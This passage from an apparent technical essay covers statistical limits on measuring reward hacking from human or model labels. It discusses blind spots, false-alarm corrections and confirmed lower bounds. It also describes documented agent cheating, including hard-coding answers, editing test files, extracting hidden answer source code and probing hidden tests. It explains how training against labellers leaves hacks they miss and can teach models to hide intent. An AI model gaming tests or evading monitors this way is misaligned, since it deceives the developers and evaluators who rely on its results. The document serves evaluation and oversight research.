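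The 2017 result is about how badly an agent may perform, and the verifier proofs are about what a monitor can find out. Both rely on two worlds that differ in the facts but produce identical observations.

### Sampling error and blind spots

Zero flags in 1,000 outputs is still informative. Suppose that, in the long run, labellers would flag a share f of the outputs. The chance that they flag none of n randomly chosen outputs is (1 − f)ⁿ. If f were 0.3%, the chance of no flags in 1,000 would be about 5%, so a higher rate would make the observed result quite surprising. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, which deals with side effects in small medical trials, gives the exact upper limit at 95% confidence as

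f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 1,000, the limit is 0.299%. It is close to 3/n when n is large. This shortcut is known as the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

The 0.3% is a limit on the labelled hacking rate. To get a limit on the true hacking rate, an evaluator has to divide it by the labellers' sensitivity. If they flag 60% of hacks, the true rate could be as high as 0.5%. If they flag 5%, it could be as high as 6%. If they flag none, the labels place no limit on the true rate. The evaluator has to estimate the sensitivity from other evidence.

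A blind spot is a class of hacks that a given judge never detects. Labellers with a blind spot may still be good at catching other hacks. If they catch every hack outside it and flag none of 1,000 outputs, those detectable hacks make up at most about 0.3% of outputs. Zero flags in 100,000 would lower this limit to about 0.003%. In both cases, hacks in the blind spot could make up 5% of outputs, or 50%. A larger sample reduces the uncertainty from not checking every output, but it doesn't reveal hacks that labellers approve when they see them.

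Labellers who sometimes flag honest work by mistake will also flag some of these hacks, but only as often as they flag honest work that looks the same, so their flags don't help distinguish the two. If an expert checks the flagged outputs and finds one of these hacks, the expert has identified it, and the labeller's flag was no more useful than choosing an output at random.

*Missing data as data* uses burglaries to explain when a count of zero is good evidence. If 99% of a city's residents report that they have not been burgled, burglary is probably rare there, but the evidence is much weaker if only 10% reply. This assumes that residents notice burglaries and report them truthfully. A burglar who photographs some documents and leaves everything in place would not appear in the reports even if every resident replied.

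Medical researchers face the same problem when they count side effects. Loke, Price and Herxheimer (2007) report in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* that active monitoring and checklists produce substantially higher counts than less focused methods. They advise reviewers to ask how rigorously researchers looked for side effects in a trial, as well as how many they found.

Better statistics for rare failures do not remove blind spots either. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next output will contain a kind of failure not yet seen in testing. Developers can check this limit after every test and stop when it is low enough, without invalidating the guarantee. The method needs a function that returns 1 for every output containing a failure. If human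 labels are used as that function, a hack in the blind spot is counted as a success every time it occurs. The limit can then fall almost to zero while the hack continues, because the method accounts for failures that have not yet happened, not for those that have already happened and been mislabelled. Even in an extension that uses a cheap and unreliable labeller, Li and colleagues still collect some true failure labels.

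### Asking more labellers

Repeated labelling helps catch hacks that are hard, but not impossible, for labellers to spot. Suppose each labeller has a 5% chance of catching a certain fault, independently of the others. If 60 labellers look at the output, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

Using this many labellers also produces many false alarms. If each labeller has a 1% chance of flagging an honest output, then 60 of them will flag about 45% of honest outputs at least once. Requiring three flags instead of one would reduce the share of honest outputs wrongly flagged to about 2%, but the share of faulty outputs caught would fall to about 58%. With 600 labellers per output and a requirement of 15 flags, both kinds of error would be below 1%. Few developers could afford this, but in principle enough labellers will reveal the difference between a 5% and a 1%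 chance of a flag.

Labellers flag hacks in a blind spot at the same rate as honest outputs, because the two look identical to them. If they flag 1% of honest outputs, they also flag 1% of these hacks, so adding labellers or changing the number of flags required will not separate the two.

Real labellers are not independent either. They often have the same instructions, time limit and screen. If 60 students all leave large integers out of their tests, the sixtieth is no more likely to find the fault than the first. Everitt and colleagues show that majority voting among sources of information must produce the right answer if at most q sources are corrupt and there are more than 2q sources in total. With five labellers, a majority is right as long as no more than two have been fooled. But a shared blind spot fools all five, and they agree on the wrong answer. Everitt and colleagues add that,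 without a limit on the number of corrupt sources, an agent cannot distinguish sources that are all accurate from sources that are all corrupt in a consistent way.

Mahran proves that adding a monitor, such as a human labeller, sharpens an evaluation only if the new monitor can tell apart two items that all the existing monitors confuse. In the build-cache case, a second labeller who reads the same disk report adds nothing, but one who can see which files other teams are using could catch the hack. Two labellers with different partial views can therefore be more useful than 60 who share the same view.

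The same is true of automatic scores. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) proves that a single score cannot reveal when an output gets a higher reward because of how it presents its content, since the same scores could come from outputs that are all honest or from outputs that all deserve less. Scoring each output again in a standard form helps only with hacks that make the two scores differ.

### Clean labels as evidence

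The absence of flags makes hacking less likely, though not certain to be absent, because labellers would probably have caught a hacking model at some point. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) defends clean results on similar grounds. Kaur compares two possible rates of harmful outputs, one twice as high as the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, finding no harm in 520 prompts shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3. These rates count only the harm that the scoring rule detects, and Kaur notes that rescoring or aggregating the results cannot add evidence.

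How much should clean labels change an evaluator's mind if some hacks may be invisible to the labellers? Suppose the evaluator initially thinks it equally likely that the model never hacks and that 5% of its outputs are hacks. If the model hacks, there is a 30% chance that all its hacks are of a kind the labellers cannot see. Otherwise, the labellers catch 80% of the hacks, so they flag 5% × 80% = 4% of all outputs. For simplicity, assume there are no false alarms.

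If the model never hacks, 200 clean labels are certain. If it hacks visibly, their probability is 0.96²⁰⁰, or about 0.03%. If it hacks invisibly, they are certain again. The probability of 200 clean labels from a hacking model is therefore

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.96²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.3002.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, then gives the probability that the model is hacking. The odds started out even, so this probability is 0.3002 / (0.3002 + 1), or about 23%.

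| Clean labels | No hacking | Visible hacking | Invisible hacking | Hacking in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 35.0% | 15.0% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 71.9% | 6.5% | 21.6% | 28.1% |
| 100 | 76.2% | 0.9% | 22.9% | 23.8% |
| 200 | 76.9% | under 0.1% | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 1,000 | 76.9% | under 0.1% | 23.1% | 23.1% |

The first 100 clean labels lower the probability of hacking from 50% to about 24%. After 200, further clean labels have almost no effect, and the probability can never fall below 0.3/1.3, or 23.1%. In Kaur's terms, the strength of evidence depends on how much a test's results differ under the two hypotheses. An invisible hacker and an honest model both receive clean labels every time, so each additional label leaves the odds between them unchanged.

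The probability of invisible hacking rises from 15% to 23%. The labels have almost ruled out visible hacking, so its probability shifts to the two remaining hypotheses. After seeing 1,000 clean labels, an evaluator should be much less worried about hacking overall, but somewhat more worried about hacking that labellers cannot see.

The 30% was an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. A lower figure could be reasonable, because a model that cheats would probably cheat clumsily some of the time, and its hacks would be unlikely to all fall within the labellers' blind spot. If the figure were 1%, 200 clean labels would bring the probability of hacking down to about 1%. The argument for a lower figure is weaker if developers have trained the model to avoid the hacks that people notice. Someone worried about that might choose 60%, and the same 200 labels would then leave the probability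 at 37.5%.

The person who chose 1% and the person who chose 60% could read a million clean labels and still disagree by the same amount, even though more data usually brings people's opinions closer together. To resolve their disagreement, they would need evidence about what the labellers miss.

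## When a human-labelled hacking rate is a true lower bound

People miss some hacks, which lowers the human-labelled hacking rate, and flag some honest outputs by mistake, which raises it. Evaluators often call the labelled rate a lower bound because of the misses, but it is higher than the true rate if the false alarms outnumber them.

### False alarms and misses

Let h be the true hacking rate, L the labelled rate, Se the labellers' sensitivity and Sp their specificity. On average,

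L = Se × h + (1 − Sp) × (1 − h).

The first term is the hacks labellers catch, and the second is the honest outputs they flag by mistake. For the earlier table of 1,000 outputs, this gives 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.069, or 6.9%.

The labelled rate understates the truth only if the missed hacks, (1 − Se) × h, outnumber the false alarms, (1 − Sp) × (1 − h). Rearranging gives the condition

h > (1 − Sp) / [(1 − Sp) + (1 − Se)].

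The right-hand side is the break-even point. Here are two cases with the same specificity, on opposite sides of it.

| | Rare hacks | Common hacks |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.2% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 50% |
| Specificity | 99% | 99% |
| Hacks caught per 10,000 outputs | 18 | 500 |
| Hacks missed | 2 | 500 |
| False alarms | about 100 | 90 |
| Labelled rate | 1.2% | 5.9% |
| Break-even true rate | 9.1% | 2.0% |

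When hacks are rare, the labelled rate is almost six times the true rate even though the labellers catch 90% of hacks, because about 85% of their flags are wrong. When hacks are common and labellers miss half of them, false alarms offset some of the misses, and the labelled rate is about 40% below the true rate. Teaching labellers to catch more hacks without reducing their false alarms raises the break-even point, the true rate above which the labelled rate is a lower bound, so labellers who caught every hack could never understate the rate.

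*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) derives the same break-even point for language models that judge whether answers are correct. A judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones overstates accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it when the true accuracy is above 75%.

Overstatement happens in practice too. Gabor and colleagues cite METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which found reward hacking in 18 of 789 runs, or 2.3%. The judge had a false-alarm rate of 4.6% and a miss rate of 16.7%. If those rates apply to the same runs, the judge flagged about 15 hacks and 35 honest runs, so counting its flags alone would have given a rate of about 6.4%. With these error rates, the judge overstates hacking whenever the true rate is below the break-even point of about 22%.

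*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) studies agents that keep a memory of past interactions. In 855 cases, it records 61 correct flags for breaches of confidentiality, 95 false alarms and one missed breach. The flagged rate was 18.2% and the true rate was 7.3%. With those error rates, the flagged rate would understate the true rate only if more than 88% of cases were breaches.

False alarms inflate a measured rate proportionally more when the category is rare. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) applied a language model to 2,977 police incident logs and used human review to adjust for its errors. The adjustment lowered the share of incidents with signs of mental ill health from 29.4% to 22.9%, and the share with signs of homelessness from 9.7% to 2.9%. As developers make reward hacking rarer, false alarms should therefore make up more of what their labellers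 flag.

### Confirming the flags

Evaluators can restore the lower bound by checking every flagged output and discarding the false alarms. The second term of the formula then disappears, and the confirmed rate is Se × h, which cannot exceed h, so evaluators do not need to know the sensitivity. In the table of 1,000 outputs, 60 confirmed hacks mean that at least 6% were hacks, whatever the 931 unflagged outputs contain.

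The further check has to be accurate, especially when hacks are rare. In the rare-hack case above, labellers flagged 18 hacks and about 100 honest outputs. If the checker confirmed all 18 hacks but also wrongly confirmed 5% of the honest outputs, the count would be about 23, more than the 20 hacks that exist.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, report that reviewers raised 147 suspected faults in one batch of conversations with an agent that takes food and drink orders. A separate verifier tried to refute each one, and confirmed 85 and explicitly rejected 22. A lower bound should count only the 85 confirmed faults, because the other suspicions may be wrong.

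If checking every flag is too expensive, an upper limit on the false-alarm rate also gives a lower bound. Suppose labellers flag at most a share a of honest outputs. Even if they catch every hack, the true rate must be at least

(L − a) / (1 − a).

With a labelled rate of 6.9% and a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, the true rate is at least 6.0%. This bound again needs no assumption about sensitivity.

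*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) measures how often models' answers align with state positions. It argues that readers should treat its figure of 10.91% as "at least 10.91%", because the judge's false-alarm rate was at most 1.5%, while the judge missed many more state-aligned answers. With a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, that bound is correct only if the judge's sensitivity was below about 88%. The formula above gives a slightly lower bound of 9.6%, which holds for any sensitivity.

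All these lower bounds apply to the outputs that the labellers examined. A claim about the model's wider behaviour must also account for chance in which outputs were sampled. If labellers confirm 60 hacks among 1,000 randomly chosen outputs, the Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% confidence interval from 4.7% to 7.6%. An evaluator can therefore say that at least 6% of the sample were hacks, but should use 4.7% as the lower bound for the population.

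*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks and reports that only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also cautions that METR's published examples of models exploiting tests come from particular tasks and set-ups, so they do not show how common such behaviour is. A confidence interval cannot fix this, because it assumes a random sample. Outputs that an evaluator chose because they looked suspicious can prove that a model hacks, but not how often.

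### EvilGenie's lower bound

The May 2026 version of EvilGenie applies this approach to programming agents. Gabor and colleagues gave agents ten minutes for each of 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a public collection of programming problems. The agent worked in a folder that contained the problem, a solution template, a testing script and most of the test cases. It could cheat by writing the expected answers into its program (hard-coding) or by changing the tests.

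Nine of the problems were ambiguous because their tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the instructions. Some of these nine were nearly impossible to pass without cheating, and agents cheated much more often on the nine than on the other 145 problems. The main comparison covered OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI running Gemini 2.5 Pro.

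The hidden tests were 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten. The language-model judges read the problem and the finished program. The third automatic method flagged agents that edited or deleted the test files. A person then reviewed every case that any method flagged as possible reward hacking, along with solutions that passed every test but that GPT-5, as a judge, had called heuristic. People reviewed 27 cases in all.

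The researchers also spot-checked unflagged solutions. There were too many to review them all, so they assumed the rest were honest. They call their result "a lower-bound on the reward-hacking prevalence of the models", which is accurate for hacks that a person confirmed.

Across all three agents, 14 solutions passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Human review found that seven were reward hacks, three were heuristic solutions, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Counting all 14 as hacks would have doubled the number of hacks found this way.

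A spot check gives only limited reassurance about the unflagged solutions. If someone checked 50 random ones and found no hacks, up to about 6% of the unflagged solutions could still be hacks, even if the checker made no mistakes. Gabor and colleagues think it unlikely that many bad solutions passed every test and got past the judge. They report that GPT-5 missed no known hacks on the unambiguous problems. But the known hacks would not include any hack that every method and spot check missed, so this result could overstate the judge's sensitivity.

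#### How the definition changes the rate

Gabor and colleagues classify heuristic solutions separately, as misaligned behaviour but not blatant reward hacking. These programs pass many of the tests without solving the problem in general. One of Claude Code's programs searched exhaustively for the answer on small inputs and returned 0 on large ones.

Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed both the visible and hidden tests because the tests covered the possible inputs poorly. With hidden tests as the only check, these programs would have passed as correct. Hidden tests can catch an agent that memorised the visible answers, but they are much less useful against a shortcut that works on both sets of tests.

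Whether such solutions count as hacks has a large effect on Claude Code's rate for the 145 unambiguous problems.

| What counts as a hack | Solutions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded answers only | 3 | 2.1% |
| Hard-coded answers and heuristic solutions | 33 | 22.8% |
| Either kind, if it passed all the visible tests | 7 | 4.8% |

The last row comes closest to counting reward hacks, defined as outputs that earn reward while failing the task. Of the 30 heuristic solutions, 24 failed at least one visible test, so they earned no reward for passing. The figure of seven comes from the paper's breakdown by test results, but according to the paper's text, all three hard-coded solutions failed the visible tests, which would make the figure six.

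Unlike the 2.1%, the 22.8% could be too high, because people did not confirm all the labels behind it. They reviewed 27 cases across all the agents and problems, so they cannot have reviewed all 30 of Claude Code's heuristic solutions.

Gemini's rate of 0.7% comes from one case, in which the agent edited the testing script but submitted a correct program. If a hack has to fail the intended task, Gemini has no confirmed hacks on these problems. So a confirmed rate is a lower bound only under the definition used by the people who confirmed the flags.

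### What an upper bound requires

To set an upper limit on the hacking rate, an evaluator has to bound how many hacks the labellers missed. If labellers catch at least a share s of all hacks, the true rate is at most the confirmed rate divided by s. For example, if the confirmed rate is 6% and labellers catch at least half of all hacks, at most 12% of outputs are hacks. Using the top of the confidence interval, 7.6%, raises the limit for the wider population to about 15%.

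The value of s has to hold for the mix of hacks the model actually produces. Suppose labellers catch 60% of hacks in a trial that contains only kinds they can recognise, but half of the model's hacks are of kinds they can't. Their sensitivity to the model's hacks is then 30%. If the confirmed rate is 6%, the evaluator would set a limit of 10%, when the true rate is 20%.

Without an assumption about sensitivity, the upper limit on the hacking rate is 100% minus the share of outputs that the evaluator independently knows to be honest. In the table of 1,000 outputs, the further check showed that nine flagged outputs were honest, so the limit is 99.1%. If a reliable test then proved that 500 of the unflagged outputs were honest, the limit would fall to 49.1%. The labellers' approval of the remaining 431 outputs would not lower it further.

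*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to use partial knowledge of a judge's errors. The method combines a small set of outputs that experts have checked with a much larger set that only the judge has labelled. It uses the small set to bound the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, then finds the failure rate that best fits all the labels within those bounds. For example, if the judge caught 8 of 10 known failures, the method would bound its sensitivity between about 60% and 88%. If it caught 80 of 100, the range would narrow to about 75% to 84%.

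The basic method reduced the estimates' average squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, and a version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. But Shen and colleagues use 75% intervals, which will sometimes exclude the judge's real error rate, and they accept some bias when that happens. Their method is designed to give a good estimate from few expert labels. It does not guarantee an upper limit, and it depends on experts recognising the failures in the small set they label.

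### Correcting the rate for known errors

An evaluator who knows both error rates can solve the earlier formula for the true rate:

h = (L + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. For the table of 1,000 outputs, it gives (0.069 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.6 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.1, the correct rate of 10%.

The denominator, known as Youden's J, is the rate at which labellers flag hacks minus the rate at which they flag honest outputs. When J is close to zero, a small error in any input can change the result enormously. If all of a model's hacks are in the labellers' blind spot, J is zero and the formula becomes 0/0, which is undefined.

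Lee and colleagues apply the correction to language-model judges. They estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity from outputs that people have also labelled, and give a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates. In simulations, intervals based on the raw rates almost never contained the true value, while about 95% of the corrected intervals did. But the corrected intervals can be wide. When they estimated how often people preferred each of six models' answers on ChatbotArena, the average width was 18 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model.

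Suppose labellers flag 60 of 100 known hacks and one of 100 known honest outputs. If they then flag 69 of 1,000 new outputs, Lee and colleagues' formula gives an interval of 3.6% to 14.1% for the hacking rate. About two-thirds of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity, because the false-alarm rate applies to every honest output and most outputs are honest. Confirming the 69 flags would take fewer checks than labelling the 200 known outputs, and would raise the lower bound to 4.7%. The correction is more useful for the upper bound, which confirming flags cannot supply.

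Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the Rogan–Gladen correction with prediction-powered inference. Prediction-powered inference measures the judge's average error on a random subset with reliable labels, then subtracts it from the judge's overall rate. They prove that it has the smaller variance in large samples. But the Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the known examples contain a different proportion of hacks from the new outputs, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can be biased in that situation.

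#### When error rates differ between models

The same judge may have different error rates on different models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that one judge had a J of 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers to biology questions and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's. Fiedler found that correcting a comparison between models with one model's error rates could reverse the result and give a narrow confidence interval around the wrong answer.

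Suppose model A hacks in 10% of outputs and model B in 15%, but labellers catch 60% of A's hacks and only 30% of B's, which are more subtle. With a specificity of 99%, they flag 6.9% of A's outputs and about 5.4% of B's. Correcting both figures with the labellers' error rates on A gives estimated hacking rates of 10% for A and 7.4% for B, so the worse model looks better. This could easily happen if B is a later version of A, since training can change which hacks labellers notice.

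Comparing two models' hacking rates is much safer if sensitivity is the same for both and false alarms are negligible. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* shows that the unknown sensitivity then cancels out of the ratio between two low rates. An evaluator could learn that one model hacks twice as often as another without knowing how often either hacks.

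#### Negative rates and silent judges

The correction can also give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applies it to a judge of recommended titles. For one film catalogue, the estimate of specificity depended on only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrects its results for its judge's errors and replaces negative corrected rates with zero. The judge, which looks for pairs of similar review comments, had a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94, so the corrected rate is zero whenever the flagged rate is below 3.2%. However, three errors in 94 are also compatible with a real false-alarm rate of about 1%. If hacking labels had that false-alarm rate and the same sensitivity, and 1% of outputs were hacks, the labels would flag about 1.9% of outputs.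 An evaluator who used the estimated false-alarm rate of 3.2% would then report a hacking rate of zero, but that zero would result from the correction and would not be evidence that hacking was absent.

Correcting a judge's flag rate can't give a useful estimate if the judge never flags anything. The food-ordering agent that Zhang and colleagues studied had an automatic gate that was supposed to stop faulty versions. The gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which human review confirmed 23 separate defects. With zero flags, the correction gives a rate of zero if specificity is perfect and a negative rate if it is any lower, provided that J is positive.

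The judge had often detected that something was wrong. In a later set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected faults in 125, but nobody had connected the gate to the judge's scores, so the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks. Sensitivity therefore depends on both what a labeller sees and how that observation reaches the final count. Human labellers could produce the same misleading zero if they notice a hack but their form has no suitable category for it.

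*ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within the limits of their assignment. Its main results are the rate of software-verified violations, which is a lower bound, and a combined rate that adds the judge's uncorrected flags. If software verified violations in 5% of runs and the judge flagged 10% of the others, the combined rate would be 14.5%. If the judge had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, correcting its flags would reduce the combined rate to 10.6%. *ScopeBench* gives the corrected rate only as a check on how much the judge's errors might matter.

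### Undetected cheating and METR's time horizons

Missed hacks can also distort measurements of a model's ability. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

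METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating attempts it detected.

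| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Effect of counting an undetected cheat as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Raises the estimate |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Raises the estimate |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given | None, because all successful cheats count anyway |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours. This is neither a lower nor an upper bound on what the model can do without cheating. Any successful cheat that METR missed would still count as a success, so the estimate could be too high. It could also be too low, because false alarms turn honest successes into failures, and the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if it had not cheated.

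METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's abilities. It could calculate how much the estimate depended on the cheating it had found, but not on any cheating it had missed. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was fairly open, since this suggested that OpenAI could also detect more worrying tendencies. If later models showed far less misbehaviour, METR could become more concerned, because those models might have learned to evade detection.

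## How training against human approval changes what labellers miss

A model can end up evading detection because training penalises only the hacks that labellers notice. Suppose a model produces 100 hacks per 1,000 outputs. Labellers always catch 80 of them, never catch the other 20, and raise no false alarms. Developers then train the model to avoid whatever the labellers flag, which removes 90% of the hacks that labellers can catch.

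| Per 1,000 outputs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks that labellers catch | 80 | 8 |
| Hacks that labellers miss | 20 | 20 |
| All hacks | 100 | 28 |
| Share of hacks missed | 20% | 71% |

The model's true hacking rate has fallen from 100 to 28 per 1,000 outputs, but the labelled rate has fallen more steeply, from 80 to 8. The labellers are as skilled and careful as before, yet their sensitivity has dropped from 80% to 29%. An evaluator who still assumed 80% sensitivity would divide 8 by 0.8 and estimate 10 hacks per 1,000 outputs instead of 28.

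The table is based on the assumption that the number of missed hacks stays at 20 after training. Training could also increase that number, because labellers approved each of those hacks. If it tripled to 60, the true hacking rate would be 6.8%. If it rose above 92, the model would hack more often than before training. Labellers would still report a rate of 0.8% in both cases.

### Which hacks survive training

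A model will not necessarily learn to exploit a judge's blind spot. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) points out that training can reinforce a hack only if the model sometimes produces it and the judge rewards it. For example, some language-model judges accept a lone opening bracket as a correct answer, but this does no harm if the model never gives that answer. Testing a judge before training therefore shows which hacks it would accept, but not which ones the model will learn.

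Task difficulty also affects how strongly training reinforces a hack. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, the model writes several answers to the same request. Each answer is reinforced according to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a hard request and the judge approves only one, which is a hack. That hack gets a value of 2.65. On an easier request, where the judge also approves six honest answers, the same hack gets 0.38. Training therefore reinforces the hack seven times as strongly on the hard request, where labellers are probably also more likely to miss it.

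Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, give evidence on when missed hacks grow and when they persist. The researchers trained small language models against two reward models that could not tell whether a factual claim was true. The first gave higher scores to confident details. Models trained against it invented details about non-existent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95% before training.

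The second reward model gave higher scores to displays of diligence. Models trained against it invented details in only 17% and 30% of tests, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead.

Both reward models scored answers about the same or slightly higher when they agreed with a user's mistaken suggestion, and such agreement hardly changed in training. In the table above, the 20 missed hacks would therefore stay at about 20 if labellers liked them no better than honest work, and would increase if labellers liked them more. An increase is a real concern with human labellers, because people tend to approve of assertive and flattering answers. Wang, Du and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding by Baker and colleagues that penalising what a monitor detects can teach a model to hide its intent, so that the remaining hacks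 are the ones the monitor misses.

### Over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied a closely related problem before anyone had measured it with human evaluators. It examined how true quality changes as training pushes a reward model's score higher. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for the labellers. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models to imitate its choices. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models and tracked both scores. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

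They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far a model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. One way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. For this method, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd).

Here α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly errors in the reward model reduce that rate. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. The researchers chose this formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed d(α − β log d). Larger reward models and more data generally gave better gold scores.

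*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains an example that helps explain the rise and fall. A model can produce three outputs, with true acceptabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is partly based on a spurious feature, so the outputs receive 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The third output is a hack, because it has the highest reward and the lowest acceptability. RLHF multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(r/λ), where r is its reward and a smaller λ means stronger optimisation, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the model starts by producing the three outputs 50%, 45% and 5% of the time.

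| Strength of optimisation (1/λ) | Good output | Mediocre output | Hack | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 74% | 17% | 9% | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 58% | under 0.1% | 42% | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 200 | 15% | under 0.1% | 85% | 0.64 | 0.48 |

Mild optimisation mainly replaces mediocre outputs with good ones. Once the mediocre outputs are gone, the only way to raise the reward further is to produce the hack more often. Before training, the reward correlates with true acceptability at about 0.72, so a test at that stage would suggest that the reward was good.

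True quality does not always fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is too high by the same amount for every output. It still ranks outputs correctly, so selecting the highest-reward output does no harm. In the experiments by Wang, Du and colleagues, true quality levelled off instead of collapsing, although 41% to 66% of the gain in the training reward had no matching gain in quality. They attribute the plateau to a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which more training reward means less true reward, so a plateau would not count as over-optimisation.

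Gao and colleagues treated the gold model's scores as the truth, so their experiment shows how training exploits differences between a reward model and the labeller it imitates, but not what happens when the labeller is also wrong. If the gold model had given higher scores to answers with invented statistics, a language model that learned to invent them would have appeared to improve.

### Wen and colleagues' human study

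Researchers need human verdicts and a separate record of which outputs are correct to find out whether training makes people miss more errors. Wen and colleagues, who had both, recruited 35 people to judge answers about long passages and 10 students to judge programs, after dismissing applicants who were careless or cheated during a trial period. For each task, the researchers sampled 250 questions and collected verdicts on a model's outputs before and after RLHF. Evaluators had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, did not know which version of the model had produced an output, and never judged the same question twice.

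Gold labels from readers with no time limit and full sets of unit tests showed which outputs were correct. The question-answering experiments used two reward models, one trained on verdicts about this task and one on general preferences from ChatbotArena.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
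| Wrong outputs approved after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Wrong verdicts before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Wrong verdicts after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Rise in approval of all outputs | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators caught fell from 59.0% to 34.9% on questions with the task-specific reward, and from 70.4% to 52.1% on programs. These rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the drop cannot be due to the trained model failing on harder questions.

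Without the gold labels, a developer would have seen approval rise by 6 to 14 points and concluded that the models had improved. Correcting for the evaluators' original sensitivity would not have revealed the mistake, because that figure no longer applied after training.

The evaluators did not seem to be trying less hard. When checking programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (an average of 558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward, and 90% on programming. The programming result is the weakest statistically, with only ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049.

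The evaluators' comments suggest that training removed the faults they had used to recognise wrong outputs. Before RLHF, the question-answering model sometimes set out to defend one answer and ended up arguing for another, or invented evidence that made no sense. Afterwards, it still invented evidence, but the evidence seemed relevant and its arguments were consistent. Wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Those from the trained model could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests, and their code was harder to read. In one case, an evaluator could easily find the fault in a program that passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, while the fault in a program that passed only 26.8% went unnoticed.

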